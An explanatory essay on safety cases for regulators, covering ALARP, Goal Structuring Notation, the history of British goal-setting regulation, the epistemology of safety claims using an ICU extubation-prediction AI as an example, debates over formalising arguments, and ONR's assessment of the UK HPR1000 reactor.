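# Safety cases as dialogue: how developers argue to regulators and assessors that a system is safe

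## What is a safety case, and who takes part in one?

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The people who build or run the system write it for someone who can reject it. British nuclear engineers were producing safety cases in the 1950s. Oil companies, railways and the armed forces adopted the practice later, and some developers of advanced AI have begun to do the same. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety frameworks.

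The most widely quoted definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. Its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for contractors, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and conclude that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment".

The Ministry defines "safe" as free from "unacceptable or intolerable" levels of harm, so a safe system can still cause some harm. Many engineers make this explicit by writing "acceptably safe". Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, examined that phrase in a paper for practitioners, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003). He wrote that absolute safety is unattainable, so the writer has to convince someone that the system is safe enough by some notion of tolerable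 risk.

The "given application" and "given environment" matter just as much, because almost anything is dangerous if people use it wrongly. Kelly asks readers to try arguing that a house-brick is safe. A brick is probably safe in a garden wall, but not on the edge of a scaffold above a pavement. So a safety case can go out of date because someone has started using the system for a new purpose, even if the system itself hasn't changed.

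### The vocabulary, with a gate as the example

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying in Britain, reduces the content of a safety case to five questions in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. They are, roughly: what are we looking at, what could go wrong, how bad could it be, what can we do about it, and what if it happens anyway?

Suppose a company installs a motorised sliding gate at the entrance to a car park under a block of flats. The application is letting residents' cars in and out, and the environment is a private car park where pedestrians have a separate door. A hazard is a situation that could cause harm, and the obvious one here is the gate moving while somebody stands in its path. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The chance that the gate crushes someone on any given day is tiny, but the injury could be fatal.

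The company therefore fits a light beam that stops the gate when anything interrupts it, and a pressure-sensitive edge that reverses the gate on contact. It also adds a hand release so that neighbours can free a trapped person. The beam and the edge might still fail on the same day, or a toddler might pass under the beam. Engineers call the risk that remains the residual risk.

In British practice, the remaining risk is small enough when it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The developer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it further, and the test deliberately favours safety. Since the ruling in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949, a developer may decline a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A second beam at knee height costs little, so the gate company would have to fit it. Employing an attendant to watch the gate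 day and night would probably be grossly disproportionate. This weighing has limits for the largest and smallest risks. The Ministry of Defence, drawing on guidance from the national safety regulator, requires its people to reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost, while for a broadly acceptable risk they can rely on current codes and established good practice.

The company now has to present all this to somebody else. It claims that the gate is acceptably safe for residents' cars at this site. Its evidence might be force measurements on the edge, a fault analysis of the beam and the inspection log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It covers why these are the hazards that matter and why these tests show that the company has dealt with them. Kelly holds that argument without evidence is unfounded and that evidence without argument is unexplained. In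 the real cases he reviewed, unexplained evidence was common, with hundreds of pages of failure tables and little explanation of what they proved. A folder of force readings has the same problem, because the reader can't learn from it how much force injures a child.

Researchers at York and at the consultancy Adelard worked out this scheme in the 1990s, building largely on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument. They also drew it. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the York version, a claim is a "goal", the way of breaking it down is a "strategy", and a piece of evidence is a "solution"; notes on "context" fix the conditions under which a goal is meant to hold. Written out as a list, the diagram for the gate would run:

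- Goal: the gate is acceptably safe for residents' cars at this site.
- Context: a private car park, with a separate door for pedestrians.
- Strategy: deal with each identified hazard in turn.
- Sub-goal: the gate cannot crush a person in its path. Solutions: force tests on the edge, fault analysis of the beams.
- Sub-goal: the gate cannot fall off its rail. Solutions: load calculation, inspection log.

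Even this toy version lets a critic point to specific weaknesses. The strategy works only if the list of hazards is complete, and nothing in the diagram supports that. If the owners turn the ground floor into a nursery, the context no longer holds and everything above it needs to be reviewed. Kelly, who helped develop the notation, reports that companies using it had better discussions with their assessors and reached agreement sooner, though he gives no measurements.

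### The case and the report

A safety case is the whole argument that a system is safe, together with all the evidence for it, including test reports and design records. A safety case report summarizes the case at one point in time. For a complicated system, the evidence is too large for one document, so the report gives the main argument and refers to the rest. The difference matters to anyone reviewing a case, though people often blur it by calling a document "the safety case".

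The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to write the report so that a reader could, in principle, trace the complete safety case from it, including any counter-evidence found. In practice the reader may see only the report because, according to the same standard, the contractor might not have to hand over the safety case itself. The Ministry therefore has to require delivery of the case in the contract if it may later want a third party to support the equipment.

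Kelly points out that an organisation can have a document titled "Safety Case" but no safety case, if the document contains no convincing argument.

### From rules to goals

For most of industrial history, nobody had to argue that a machine was safe. Laws specified how to build it, and inspectors checked. In 1862, the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in the north of England and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, cites this requirement as a typical early safety law, with one remedy for one specific hazard. Such prescriptive rules are easy to enforce, since an inspector only has to count the shafts. But they are written after an accident, and they don't help with a machine that can fail in a new way.

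Later guidelines prescribed the evidence but not the design. DO-178C, the current guidelines for airliner software, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs. A developer shows that it has met them, but the guidelines do not explain why meeting them makes the software safe enough. With a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence as well as the design, and has to justify its choice of evidence. Kelly describes a prescriptive requirement as a safety argument that a third party has already made on the developer's behalf.

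Britain moved towards goal-setting regulation after a committee under Lord Robens reported in 1972. The committee held that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. For the car park, a prescriptive rule would name the type of safety edge to fit, whereas a goal-setting rule would require that the gate not injure anyone, so far as is reasonably practicable, and leave the company to show how it meets that goal. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. It did not require safety cases, but the Military Aviation Authority credits the new framework with making them widespread in high-risk industries. Some prescription remains, since a defence contractor must still show in its safety case that it has complied with the relevant laws and standards.

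A practical reason for shifting the burden this way, according to Kelly (2011), is that developers know more about their products than regulators do.

The nuclear industry used safety cases before Robens. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the 1950s, while Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to 1965. Both dates fit Rushby's account, in which British engineers wrote safety cases for reactor designs after the Windscale accident of 1957 and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. These early cases were narratives about the design. The demand for an explicit argument came in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American type of reactor that relied more on computers, even for emergency shutdown, and engineers found no good way to fit computers into these narratives.

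Safety cases became a requirement for offshore oil in the UK after the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Until then, inspectors had enforced one set of rigid regulations on every installation, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the first of his 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. The minister who presented his report to Parliament said that a new installation should not start work until the regulator had accepted its case (Hansard, 1990). Ministers made the resulting regulations in November 1992 and they took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. Some accounts therefore date them to 1992 and others to 1993.

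Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents had fallen by more than 75% within a decade. This is encouraging, but other things also changed after Piper Alpha, so the figure can't show how much of the fall was due to safety cases. Habli and colleagues found very little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety.

Railways and defence also adopted safety cases. Kelly says the Clapham rail crash and Piper Alpha, both in 1988, helped prompt the new approach. Defence standards already called for safety cases in the 1990s. In January 2005 the Ministry of Defence stopped mandating specific processes in its main safety standard and told suppliers to justify their systems by explicit argument. In *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, Hamilton welcomed the change for its flexibility.

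### Three parties

The developer is whoever builds or operates the system, and UK law often calls it the "dutyholder". It wants permission to go ahead, chooses the methods and evidence, and carries the burden of proof. The Military Aviation Authority compares the developer's position to that of a defence lawyer before a jury, except that nobody presumes the system innocent.

An assessor is a reviewer who did not write the case and checks whether its argument holds. Assessors can question the reasoning, ask for records and report what they find, but they usually cannot forbid anything. How well they can review a case depends on who appoints them and what they get to see. In British defence projects, the Ministry of Defence, not the contractor, appoints the independent safety auditor. The contractor has to allow "reasonable access" to its safety information and give early warning of any unavoidable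 restriction, such as a foreign export control.

The regulator is the public body that can permit, restrict or stop the system's use. It needs good enough grounds for a decision without repeating the design work. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), for instance, assess nuclear safety cases against principles the office wrote for that purpose. Review practices vary a good deal between industries.

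The Ministry of Defence both creates risks and regulates them, so it keeps its regulators in a separate part of the organisation. A named "accountable person", not the contractor who wrote the case, judges whether a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under the Ministry's guidance for project teams, ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the safety case includes any outside regulator's approvals and rejections, along with the evidence the teams submitted.

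Cullen expected the exchange to last as long as the platform, and he wanted the safety case to be part of a "continuing dialogue between the operator and a regulatory body". He also called it the means by which the operator "demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe, so the safety case has two readers from the start, the regulator and the operator. Defence contractors may have a third, because the Ministry can ask for a "command summary", which condenses the report for the officer who has to run the equipment. The same evidence underlies what each of them reads, but each has a different decision to make.

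## What kind of claim is "this system is safe", and why is it argued informally?

When a developer tells a regulator that a system is acceptably safe, the regulator has to work out what would make the claim true and how sure anyone can be of it. Kaas and Habli (2024) argue in *Assuring AI safety* that the claim describes the system, and that a developer with a good safety case can know it is true, though not infallibly. Their main example is an AI system that predicts when each intensive care patient is ready for extubation, the removal of the tube that connects the patient's windpipe to a ventilator. Removing the tube too early or too late can harm the patient.

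### The threshold behind the claim

A descriptive claim is about how things are, such as "the system wrongly marked 5% of the test patients as ready". A normative claim is about how things ought to be, such as "the hospital ought to use the system". Calling something "safe" seems to make both kinds of claim, since people mostly call a lift safe when they want someone to get into it.

Kaas and Habli use the lift to distinguish the value judgement from the factual claim. Suppose the rule is that the cables must be a hundred times stronger than the lift and its load require. Engineers can measure whether the cables meet this rule. Someone might object that the factor should be a thousand, but that would be a disagreement with the rule, not the measurement. On this view, people made the value judgement when they chose the factor of a hundred, and an engineer who now calls the lift safe is only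 reporting that the cables meet it.

This works well if the parties settle the threshold first. According to Yuan and Kelly, the stakeholders in a safety argument first agree on a goal, such as that a device must not harm people, and the developers then make specific claims, such as that its radiation never exceeds a certain intensity. But the goal in this example contains no number, so the developer decides which intensity is harmless enough after the goal has been agreed.

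Often there is no agreed number. The gate company has to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but no table lists the cost at which a further precaution becomes grossly disproportionate. The company must argue that point, so it has to weigh values within the safety case. Standard advice on writing safety arguments has the same effect. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe it as best practice to spell out what "adequately" addressed means for each hazard, so a developer who follows this advice sets the standard that it then claims to have met.

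The ventilator system has the same problem. It gives each patient a readiness score, and someone has to choose the score at which it recommends extubation. A strict cut-off keeps some patients on the ventilator longer than necessary, while a lax one takes more of them off too soon. Two hospitals could accept the same test results but weigh these harms differently, and so disagree about whether the system is safe without either making a factual mistake. Test results can't confirm that "the system is acceptably safe" until someone decides how many premature extubations are tolerable.

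Kaas and Habli concede part of this in a footnote. They maintain only that the two dimensions can be separated in concept, and write that this may be hard in practice because two people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it meets a given requirement. Values also affect which evidence people gather. This concession applies even when everyone has agreed on the threshold, so it is broader than the problem of the missing number.

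That is still useful to a regulator. If the regulator rejects a case because the measurements are poor, the developer can test more. If it rejects the case because the developer chose too low a standard, more testing won't help, and the two have to argue about the standard.

### Knowledge that can turn out to be wrong

Kaas and Habli next argue that a safety case supports a claim to knowledge, which is more than a sincere belief. On a traditional analysis, a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they have good justification for believing it. The philosopher Edmund Gettier pointed out in 1963 that a person can meet all these conditions by luck. Suppose testers mistakenly run every test on last month's version of the ventilator software. Every test passes, so they conclude that the current version is safe, and it happens to be. Their belief is true and they have reasons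 for it, but it would be odd to say that they know the current version is safe.

Kaas and Habli therefore add a condition from the philosophical theory of process reliabilism. The belief must come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Reading and understanding the results of safety tests might be such a process, but testing without checking the version number is not.

Much then depends on the track record of safety cases, which, as Habli himself has pointed out, hardly anyone has studied. A reliabilist can reply that a process only has to be reliable, not proven reliable. That may be enough for the developer to know that the system is safe, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether the developer knows this. It is also unclear which process should count, because engineers may be very good at interpreting test results in general but much worse at interpreting them for a new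 kind of neural network.

Finally, this knowledge is fallible, because a well-justified belief can still be false. If the belief is false, the developer didn't know what they claimed to know. One accident doesn't necessarily prove that. If the claim was that the system would kill fewer than one patient in a million, a death is compatible with it. The claim is false if the risk was higher all along, perhaps because of a hazard that nobody had listed.

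Kaas and Habli give two reasons why safety claims about AI are fallible. One is that safety cases use informal argument, which rarely establishes anything with certainty. The other is the nature of AI systems. Developers often choose a learning algorithm because it works well enough, without fully understanding it, and the system may not do what they intended. A clinician can see that a system received a patient's sedation level and recommended extubation, but not how it reached that recommendation. The setting can also change, so a system trained on patients at King's College Hospital in London might systematically misjudge patients in Tokyo.

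The second reason is stronger. Even a strictly logical proof of the safety claim would start from measurements and assumptions about the hospital, any of which could be wrong, so making the argument formal would not make it infallible.

Before AI safety cases existed, Holloway and Johnson's *Reducing Our Ignorance* described the safety of software systems as mainly a matter of what people know and how confident they can be in it. Rushby's *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017) also starts from justified belief but requires the argument to be "indefeasible", a philosophical term for a justification that no further information would overturn. Rushby still accepts that assurance cannot give an absolute guarantee, because engineers have limited resources and an almost unlimited number of circumstances to consider. In practice, then, he differs from Kaas and Habli mostly over how thoroughly a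 developer must search for defeaters before it may claim to know that its system is safe.

### Proof and ordinary argument

An engineer who calls an argument "formal" may mean several things. Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, separates three of them:

- The argument follows explicit rules about how its parts may connect. GSN has such rules, although people write ordinary sentences in its boxes.
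- The argument uses symbols instead of words. "The thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground" becomes "¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en".
- The argument is deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An inductive argument makes its conclusion likely, and new evidence can still overturn it.

Deduction is attractive because a reader who accepts the premises and finds no mistake in the steps has nothing left to dispute. Writing the argument in symbols also makes it more precise. Kaas and Habli use an example much like this one: "The battery is flat, and the robot has stopped, or the patient is hungry." If A, B and C stand for its three parts, ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", a reader can't tell whether the sentence means A ∧ (B ∨ C) or (A ∧ B) ∨ C. If the battery is full and the patient is hungry, the first reading is false and the second is true.

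Most safety arguments are inductive. Graydon describes a typical one: the engineers looked for hazards adequately and dealt with every hazard they found, so they have dealt with all the hazards. An accident involving a hazard they missed would refute the conclusion. The engineers could make the argument deductive by changing the first premise to "the engineers have found all the hazards", but they could support that premise only inductively, so the uncertainty would move to the premise.

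Kaas and Habli favour informal arguments partly because more people can follow them. A patient can follow a doctor's reasons for trusting the ventilator system, but few patients can follow a proof. Formal models also simplify the world, and they may omit the details that matter, such as how tired nurses respond to the system's notifications. Informal arguments are also open to challenge, because they come with conditions under which the conclusion would fail, and a critic can begin with any condition they think holds. Kaas and Habli regard this as a benefit for safety claims, which people ought to question and re-evaluate. However, informal arguments are hard to judge, especially when the writer and the reader have very different backgrounds.

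### Toulmin's model

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin modelled argument on the law courts instead of mathematics. He thought that "premise" and "conclusion" were too few categories to describe how people reason in practice. In Kaas and Habli's example, a developer says that the neural network is safe to deploy because its accuracy was high, "at an AUC-ROC value of 0.94". The table sets out this argument in Toulmin's terms, with an invented warrant, backing and qualifier.

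| Part | What it does | Ventilator system |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Gives the point at issue | The system is acceptably safe to use in this intensive care unit. |
| Data | Gives the facts offered in support | The system scored an AUC-ROC of 0.94 on test patients. |
| Warrant | Explains why the data support the claim | A system that separates ready from unready patients this well will cause few premature extubations, given a strict cut-off and a clinician who makes the final decision. |
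| Backing | Supports the warrant | Past records show what happened to patients whom the system would have recommended for extubation. |
| Qualifier | Shows how strong the conclusion is | "Very probably" |
| Rebuttal | Lists conditions that would defeat the claim | The unit's patients differ from those in the training data, or untrained staff use the system. |

The AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen patient who was ready for extubation a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1, so 0.94 is high.

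If the developer says this to a colleague on the same project, the developer may not need to state the warrant, because both of them know what the figure measures and why they care about it. A clinician about to use the system needs much more explanation. Kaas and Habli say the developer may have to explain what kind of network it is, what AUC-ROC means, why it measures accuracy, and how accuracy relates to safe operation.

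The last of these is harder than it looks, because AUC-ROC measures how well the system ranks patients, while the danger depends on where the hospital puts the cut-off. Suppose the scores of the ready and unready patients form two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC-ROC of 0.94, one cut-off would pass 86 of every 100 ready patients and 14 of every 100 unready ones. A stricter one would pass only 2 of every 100 unready patients, but it would leave 44 of every 100 ready patients on the ventilator. To argue from 0.94 to "safe", the developer therefore has to say which cut-off the hospital will use and why that balance of harms is acceptable. The clinician's question brought up this problem, which the colleague who nodded at the figure might never have raised. That is a good practical reason to write warrants down even when the first readers don't need them.

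Toulmin's model does not determine when to stop asking questions. The clinician could ask how the developer knows that the test records were correct, and the answer would be another argument with its own data. Graydon and Holloway (2015), in *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass*, observe that a developer could replace any item of evidence in a safety case with further argument, and that models of informal argument give little guidance on when to do so. Lawyers have practical rules for this that are specific to their field, and Graydon and Holloway set out to find something similar for safety.

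### The dispute over formalising safety cases

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks engineers gave up too much when they followed Toulmin, whose continuing influence he calls "unfortunate". In logic, people can check the reasoning separately from the subject matter. Anyone who accepts "A implies B" and "A" has to accept "B", whatever the letters stand for. Toulmin's approach loses this separation. Rushby attributes this to Toulmin's concern with fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises. Rushby would rather adapt logic to cope with uncertain evidence than abandon logic.

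The strength of this objection depends on how much the parties agree on. Engineers who share a specification are in the position Rushby describes. But if a developer and a regulator disagree about how many premature extubations are tolerable, their dispute is ethical, and Toulmin meant his approach for such disputes.

Rushby's own proposals leave a lot of room for human judgement. *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010), as summarised by Graydon, suggests translating the parts of a safety case that allow it into symbolic logic and checking them by computer. A reviewer who had read a document and found it adequate would record that judgement as an axiom. Experts would have more time for questions that need expertise, and GSN diagrams could still be used. *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) separates judgement from deduction more sharply. People first judge whether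 each piece of evidence is credible enough to accept as a premise, and the rest of the argument is ordinary deduction.

One benefit of strict deduction would be to expose hidden assumptions. Suppose engineers show that part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. To conclude that the part is always safe, they must also assume that the aircraft has no other modes, and a strict deduction would require them to state this assumption. Rushby also worries about large safety cases with many authors. The team that writes a sub-claim and the team that relies on it must understand it in the same way, and he finds that the popular notations leave too much of their meaning undefined.

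Graydon asked whether anyone had shown that formalisation helps. He searched four digital libraries and selected twenty papers that proposed formalising safety arguments or similar arguments. Few of them made explicit claims about the benefits, and none offered substantial evidence. Only one paper tried to show that the problem formalisation is meant to solve existed. It cited a review by Greenwell and colleagues, who had found logical fallacies in three real safety arguments.

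Graydon re-examined the types of fallacy found in that review. The 45 instances included 16 of using the wrong reasons for a claim, 10 of ambiguous language and 5 of leaving out key evidence. None of the types was strictly formal, meaning detectable from the argument's form alone. A proof checker would probably have missed them, because it works on symbols, not what they refer to. To illustrate this, Graydon wrote a short program with two premises, that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. The computer proved that Desert Bank, a financial institution, is next to a river.

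People who review the informal parts also need to read the parts a machine checks, because a premise can look fine until they see how the argument uses it. For example, "this task finishes within 250 milliseconds" might come from a test in which nothing interrupted the task, while the argument applies it to a system where interruptions are common.

Formalisation also has drawbacks. Software engineers learn symbolic logic at university, but many of the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who need to read the safety case do not. If these readers misunderstand the formal argument and make more mistakes than the proof checker catches, formalisation could make systems less safe.

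This is strong evidence that the advocates had not made their case, but weaker evidence that they were wrong. Greenwell's numbers come from human reviewers of three arguments, and two of those reviewers each missed fallacies that the other found. If people are bad at spotting formal fallacies, their count will be too low. Rushby had some reason to suspect this, since theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own proofs. Graydon acknowledges that nobody knows how often human reviewers miss formal fallacies, and suggests experiments to find out. Volunteers could review the same argument with and without software that checks its form, and readers from different professions could take comprehension tests on formal and informal versions.

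Rushby and Graydon disagree less than the title of Graydon's paper suggests, which asks whether formal arguments are "a solution in search of a problem". Rushby had called for experiments, and Graydon credits him as the only author in the survey to present the benefits of formal arguments as a hypothesis. Later researchers have tried to combine formal methods with informal reasoning. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) use machine-checked logic, which can test a safety case for consistency, but acknowledge that such cases are primarily for people to read. Kaas and Habli also point to earlier attempts at this combination, and cite a 2014 workshop paper by Habli and Kelly, *Balancing the Formal and Informal in Safety Case Arguments*.

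A sensible division would be to use proof where the premises are already precise, as when a developer shows that software matches its specification, and ordinary language to argue whether the specification makes anyone safe. Most readers of a safety case care about the second question.

### The story and the schools of thought

Because the argument is in ordinary language, the developer can tell it as a story. Kaas and Habli say that the story should cover what it means for this particular system to be safe, how the system achieves that, and why one should be confident that the developer has managed the risks appropriately. They recommend adapting it to each reader, with help from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. For the managers of an intensive care unit, it might run like this:

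> In this unit, "safe" means that patients come off the ventilator too early no more often than before we had the system, and wait no longer to come off it. The system recommends extubation when a patient's score passes a strict cut-off, but a trained clinician examines the patient and decides. We limited the number of notifications so that staff would not start to ignore them. We are confident in the system because we compared its advice with the records of past patients from this unit, including the oldest and the most seriously ill, and then ran it for three months without showing anyone its advice. We check its results every month and will switch it off if early extubations rise.

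The facts are invented, but a manager could still question nearly every sentence. Three months may be too short, for example, and "than before" is a poor standard if the unit used to do badly. The first sentence also contains the value judgement about the threshold, so the manager can dispute that too.

Some engineers would disagree that this is the purpose of a safety case. Graydon described several "schools of thought" on the question in a 2017 workshop paper, and Kaas and Habli discuss three of them. According to the first, a safety case should show how the design satisfies the safety requirements, level by level. According to the second, it should document the story of the system's safety and communicate it to different audiences. According to the third, it is a means of establishing confidence in safety claims. Kaas and Habli draw on the second and third without committing to any school,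 and they note that the schools are not mutually exclusive.

The aims can still conflict. To satisfy the first school, the ventilator team would have to trace every requirement, such as "never recommend extubation for a heavily sedated patient", through the design to specific code and its tests. An engineer who later changes the code needs this detail, but it would obscure the story that the managers want to read. Habli and colleagues ask whether one safety case can do everything people expect of it, and do it all at once. The consultancy NCC Group (2024) takes a more relaxed view. Its lecture slides give an assurance case two roles, communicating with people and recording the developer's understanding and reasoning, and say that both roles are needed for a system to be trusted and trustworthy.

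### A separate argument for confidence

Hawkins and colleagues think that many safety cases are hard to read because they mix two arguments. One explains how the system keeps each risk under control, and the other explains why anyone should believe the first. Writers who combine them tend to include anything that might bear on safety, "just in case". The result is long and rambling, and its weak points are easy to overlook.

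The proposal is to write a separate safety argument and confidence argument, and to link them. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system and its parts, and each must have a direct role in controlling a hazard. For the ventilator system, it would include "a clinician examines every patient before extubation". The claim "two experienced doctors checked the test records" goes into the confidence argument, because it gives readers a reason to trust the test results but doesn't make any patient safer.

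The two arguments connect at each assumption in the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues mark three kinds of assumption on the GSN diagram. The ventilator team assumes that dealing with the listed hazards makes the system safe, that the list is right for this unit, and that the test results support the claim they sit under. For each assumption, the team must use the confidence argument to give reasons to believe it, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, and argue that these gaps are too small to worry about.

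Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an "assurance deficit". For example, there is a deficit if nobody has tested the system on patients over eighty. The missing test might have gone well or badly, so a list of deficits shows a reviewer where there could be evidence against the system. Without the list, the reviewer would have no obvious place to start looking.

This separation fits Kaas and Habli's account well. The safety argument supports the description of the system, and the confidence argument supports the claim to know that the description is true. The testers who ran last month's software could have written a flawless safety argument. Their mistake would show up only in the confidence argument, where somebody has to explain why the test results apply to the current version.

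Engineers were reasoning about confidence long before they drew diagrams of it. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* gives the example of an older edition of the airliner software guidelines, which requires developers to determine the longest time a program can take to run. They can't establish this beyond all doubt, so they and their assessors have to consider how far to trust the figure. Rushby finds something similar in the current edition, DO-178C. One section covers checking that the software requirements correctly reflect those of the whole system, but it also includes an objective that the software requirements be verifiable. Rushby suggests that this objective is meant to raise confidence in the main check.

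The proposal has had some influence. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, includes a chapter on separate arguments for risk, confidence and conformance. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method on a hypothetical drug infusion pump, which shows that it is workable but not that reviewers find more mistakes with it. Busy readers may also look only at the safety argument, which is cleaner and sounds more certain once the doubts have been moved out of it.

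The confidence argument still requires judgement. Its evidence can also be questioned, and Hawkins and colleagues would have the developer continue until "no reasonable observer would deny" that the evidence supports the claim. The developer must then argue that the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. For the ventilator system, this could mean deciding whether to use it on an eighty-five-year-old when nobody has tested it on patients of that age. Measurement cannot answer that question, so the developer and the hospital have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept, just as they had to agree on how many premature extubations were tolerable.

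## How does the exchange with a regulator run in established industries?

In the British nuclear industry, a developer and a regulator settle such questions over several years of meetings and written exchanges. A company with a new type of reactor usually begins with a Generic Design Assessment (GDA). The nuclear regulator, ONR, and the Environment Agency created the GDA in 2006 to examine a design before anyone has chosen a site or an operator. It is voluntary, though the government expects reactor designers to use it.

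If the design passes, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation and the Environment Agency issues a matching statement. Neither document allows anyone to build. The future operator still needs a site licence and must get ONR's consent before starting safety-related construction.

### From first submission to decision

The UK HPR1000 is a Chinese-designed pressurised water reactor of about 1,180 megawatts, proposed for Bradwell-on-Sea in Essex. China General Nuclear and the French company EDF set up a joint company to take the design through ONR's assessment. They asked to enter it in October 2016, and ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) covers the next five years.

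| Step | Dates | What ONR examined | Safety report submitted by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January to November 2017 | Nothing yet; the parties prepared | Preliminary report |
| 2 | November 2017 to November 2018 | The claims | Pre-construction report, version 0 |
| 3 | November 2018 to February 2020 | The arguments behind the claims | Version 1 |
| 4 | February 2020 to January 2022 | The evidence | Version 2 |

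This order lets ONR object to a claim before the developer has paid for all the evidence for it. Even in Step 1, inspectors held long discussions with the developer in Britain and China about what they would expect to see.

Step 4 was by far the largest. The developer submitted more than 3,400 documents, and over 40 specialist inspectors examined them across 21 technical disciplines. The regulators held 656 technical meetings with the developer during this step, all remote because of the pandemic. Over the whole assessment, ONR placed 26 contracts with outside specialists, worth about £9.3 million.

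Even so, ONR read only a sample. For example, its civil engineers checked how the developer had applied its design methods in six areas, including the fuel building and the protection against a deliberate aircraft crash. An acceptance therefore depends partly on the assumption that the developer did the rest equally well.

### Queries, observations and issues

ONR has three grades of formal question:

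- A regulatory query asks for clarification or more information, and does not imply that anything is wrong. The two regulators raised 1,774.
- A regulatory observation identifies a potential shortfall that the developer must do new work to resolve. They raised 60.
- A regulatory issue identifies a shortfall serious enough to prevent acceptance. They raised none.

ONR alone raised 1,681 of the queries and 56 of the observations, or about thirty queries for every observation, so most of the written exchange was about understanding the case. The developer proposes a plan for resolving each observation, and ONR publishes the observation, the plan and the closing letter.

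Some of the work improved the argument rather than the reactor. Early in Step 4, ONR gave the whole safety case a "health check", and the developer brought in British contractors to make it easier to trace each claim through its argument to the evidence.

In January 2022, ONR concluded that the design could be built and operated in Great Britain in a way that is "acceptably safe and secure", provided that site conditions fall within the range the developer had assumed and the future operator resolves 243 remaining findings. Both regulators issued their acceptances in February 2022, according to the UK government.

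An earlier design, Westinghouse's AP1000, at first received only an interim acceptance, with 51 issues outstanding. ONR records that Westinghouse came back in 2014 to resolve them, and the design did not get full acceptance until March 2017.

The developer of the UK HPR1000 made 95 design changes as a result of work done for the assessment. In one review of hazards inside the plant, it decided to reorient about 300 valves. But it is hard to know how many changes a regulator caused, because developers also learn from other plants. At Hinkley Point C, the developer counted 7,000 changes to its reactor design. ONR could not establish what all of these changes were, and it found that many came from experience on other projects or from the site itself. ONR has an interest in that finding, since it suggests that regulation caused fewer of the changes.

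### The observation that changed a backup system

A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so a plant needs equipment that reliably stops the reaction and starts the cooling. British practice is to have two such systems. The main one usually runs on software. The backup, called the diverse actuation system, uses simple electronic hardware, so that one software fault cannot disable both.

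The developer of the UK HPR1000 reactor proposed a backup system that used complex programmable hardware, belonged to a lower safety class than international standards call for, and was not designed to keep working after any single component failed. On 13 November 2018 ONR raised these three features in the first observation of its assessment. ONR's *Diverse Actuation System Design Shortfalls* (2018) describes them as "a significant shortfall" and asks for a "suitable and sufficient justification" of each. The developer had three weeks to acknowledge the observation and eight to agree a plan.

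ONR had formally asked only for reasons, not for a redesign. But it cited the relevant standards and three earlier reactors, so the developer would have had to explain why its design should be the exception. The developer chose a hardware-based backup instead, which ONR judged different enough from the main system. ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-UKHPR1000-0001* (2021) ended the matter on 31 March 2021, more than two years after it began. One question remained for the detailed design, whether the backup would fail safely if it lost power.

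ONR later raised much the same matter with Holtec, an American company, in *Diverse Actuation System Design*, and Holtec committed to moving its backup to a platform without computers. Such decisions build up into something like case law. A developer can still depart from them but has to argue hard to do so. This makes the regulator more predictable but removes some of the freedom that goal-setting regulation was supposed to give.

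### What "demonstrate" means

British safety regulations often require the developer to "demonstrate" something. Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003), in *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, point out that the dictionary sense of the word is scientific proof, which nobody can give for the safety of a whole plant. They take the regulations to require a reasoned explanation.

ONR's expectations fit this reading. To show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, a reactor developer has to explain how the design evolved from earlier ones to become safer, and how it follows good practice. The developer also has to use risk assessment to look for further improvements, and conclude that no reasonably practicable ones are left. An inspector can challenge that conclusion by naming one cheap measure that the developer overlooked.

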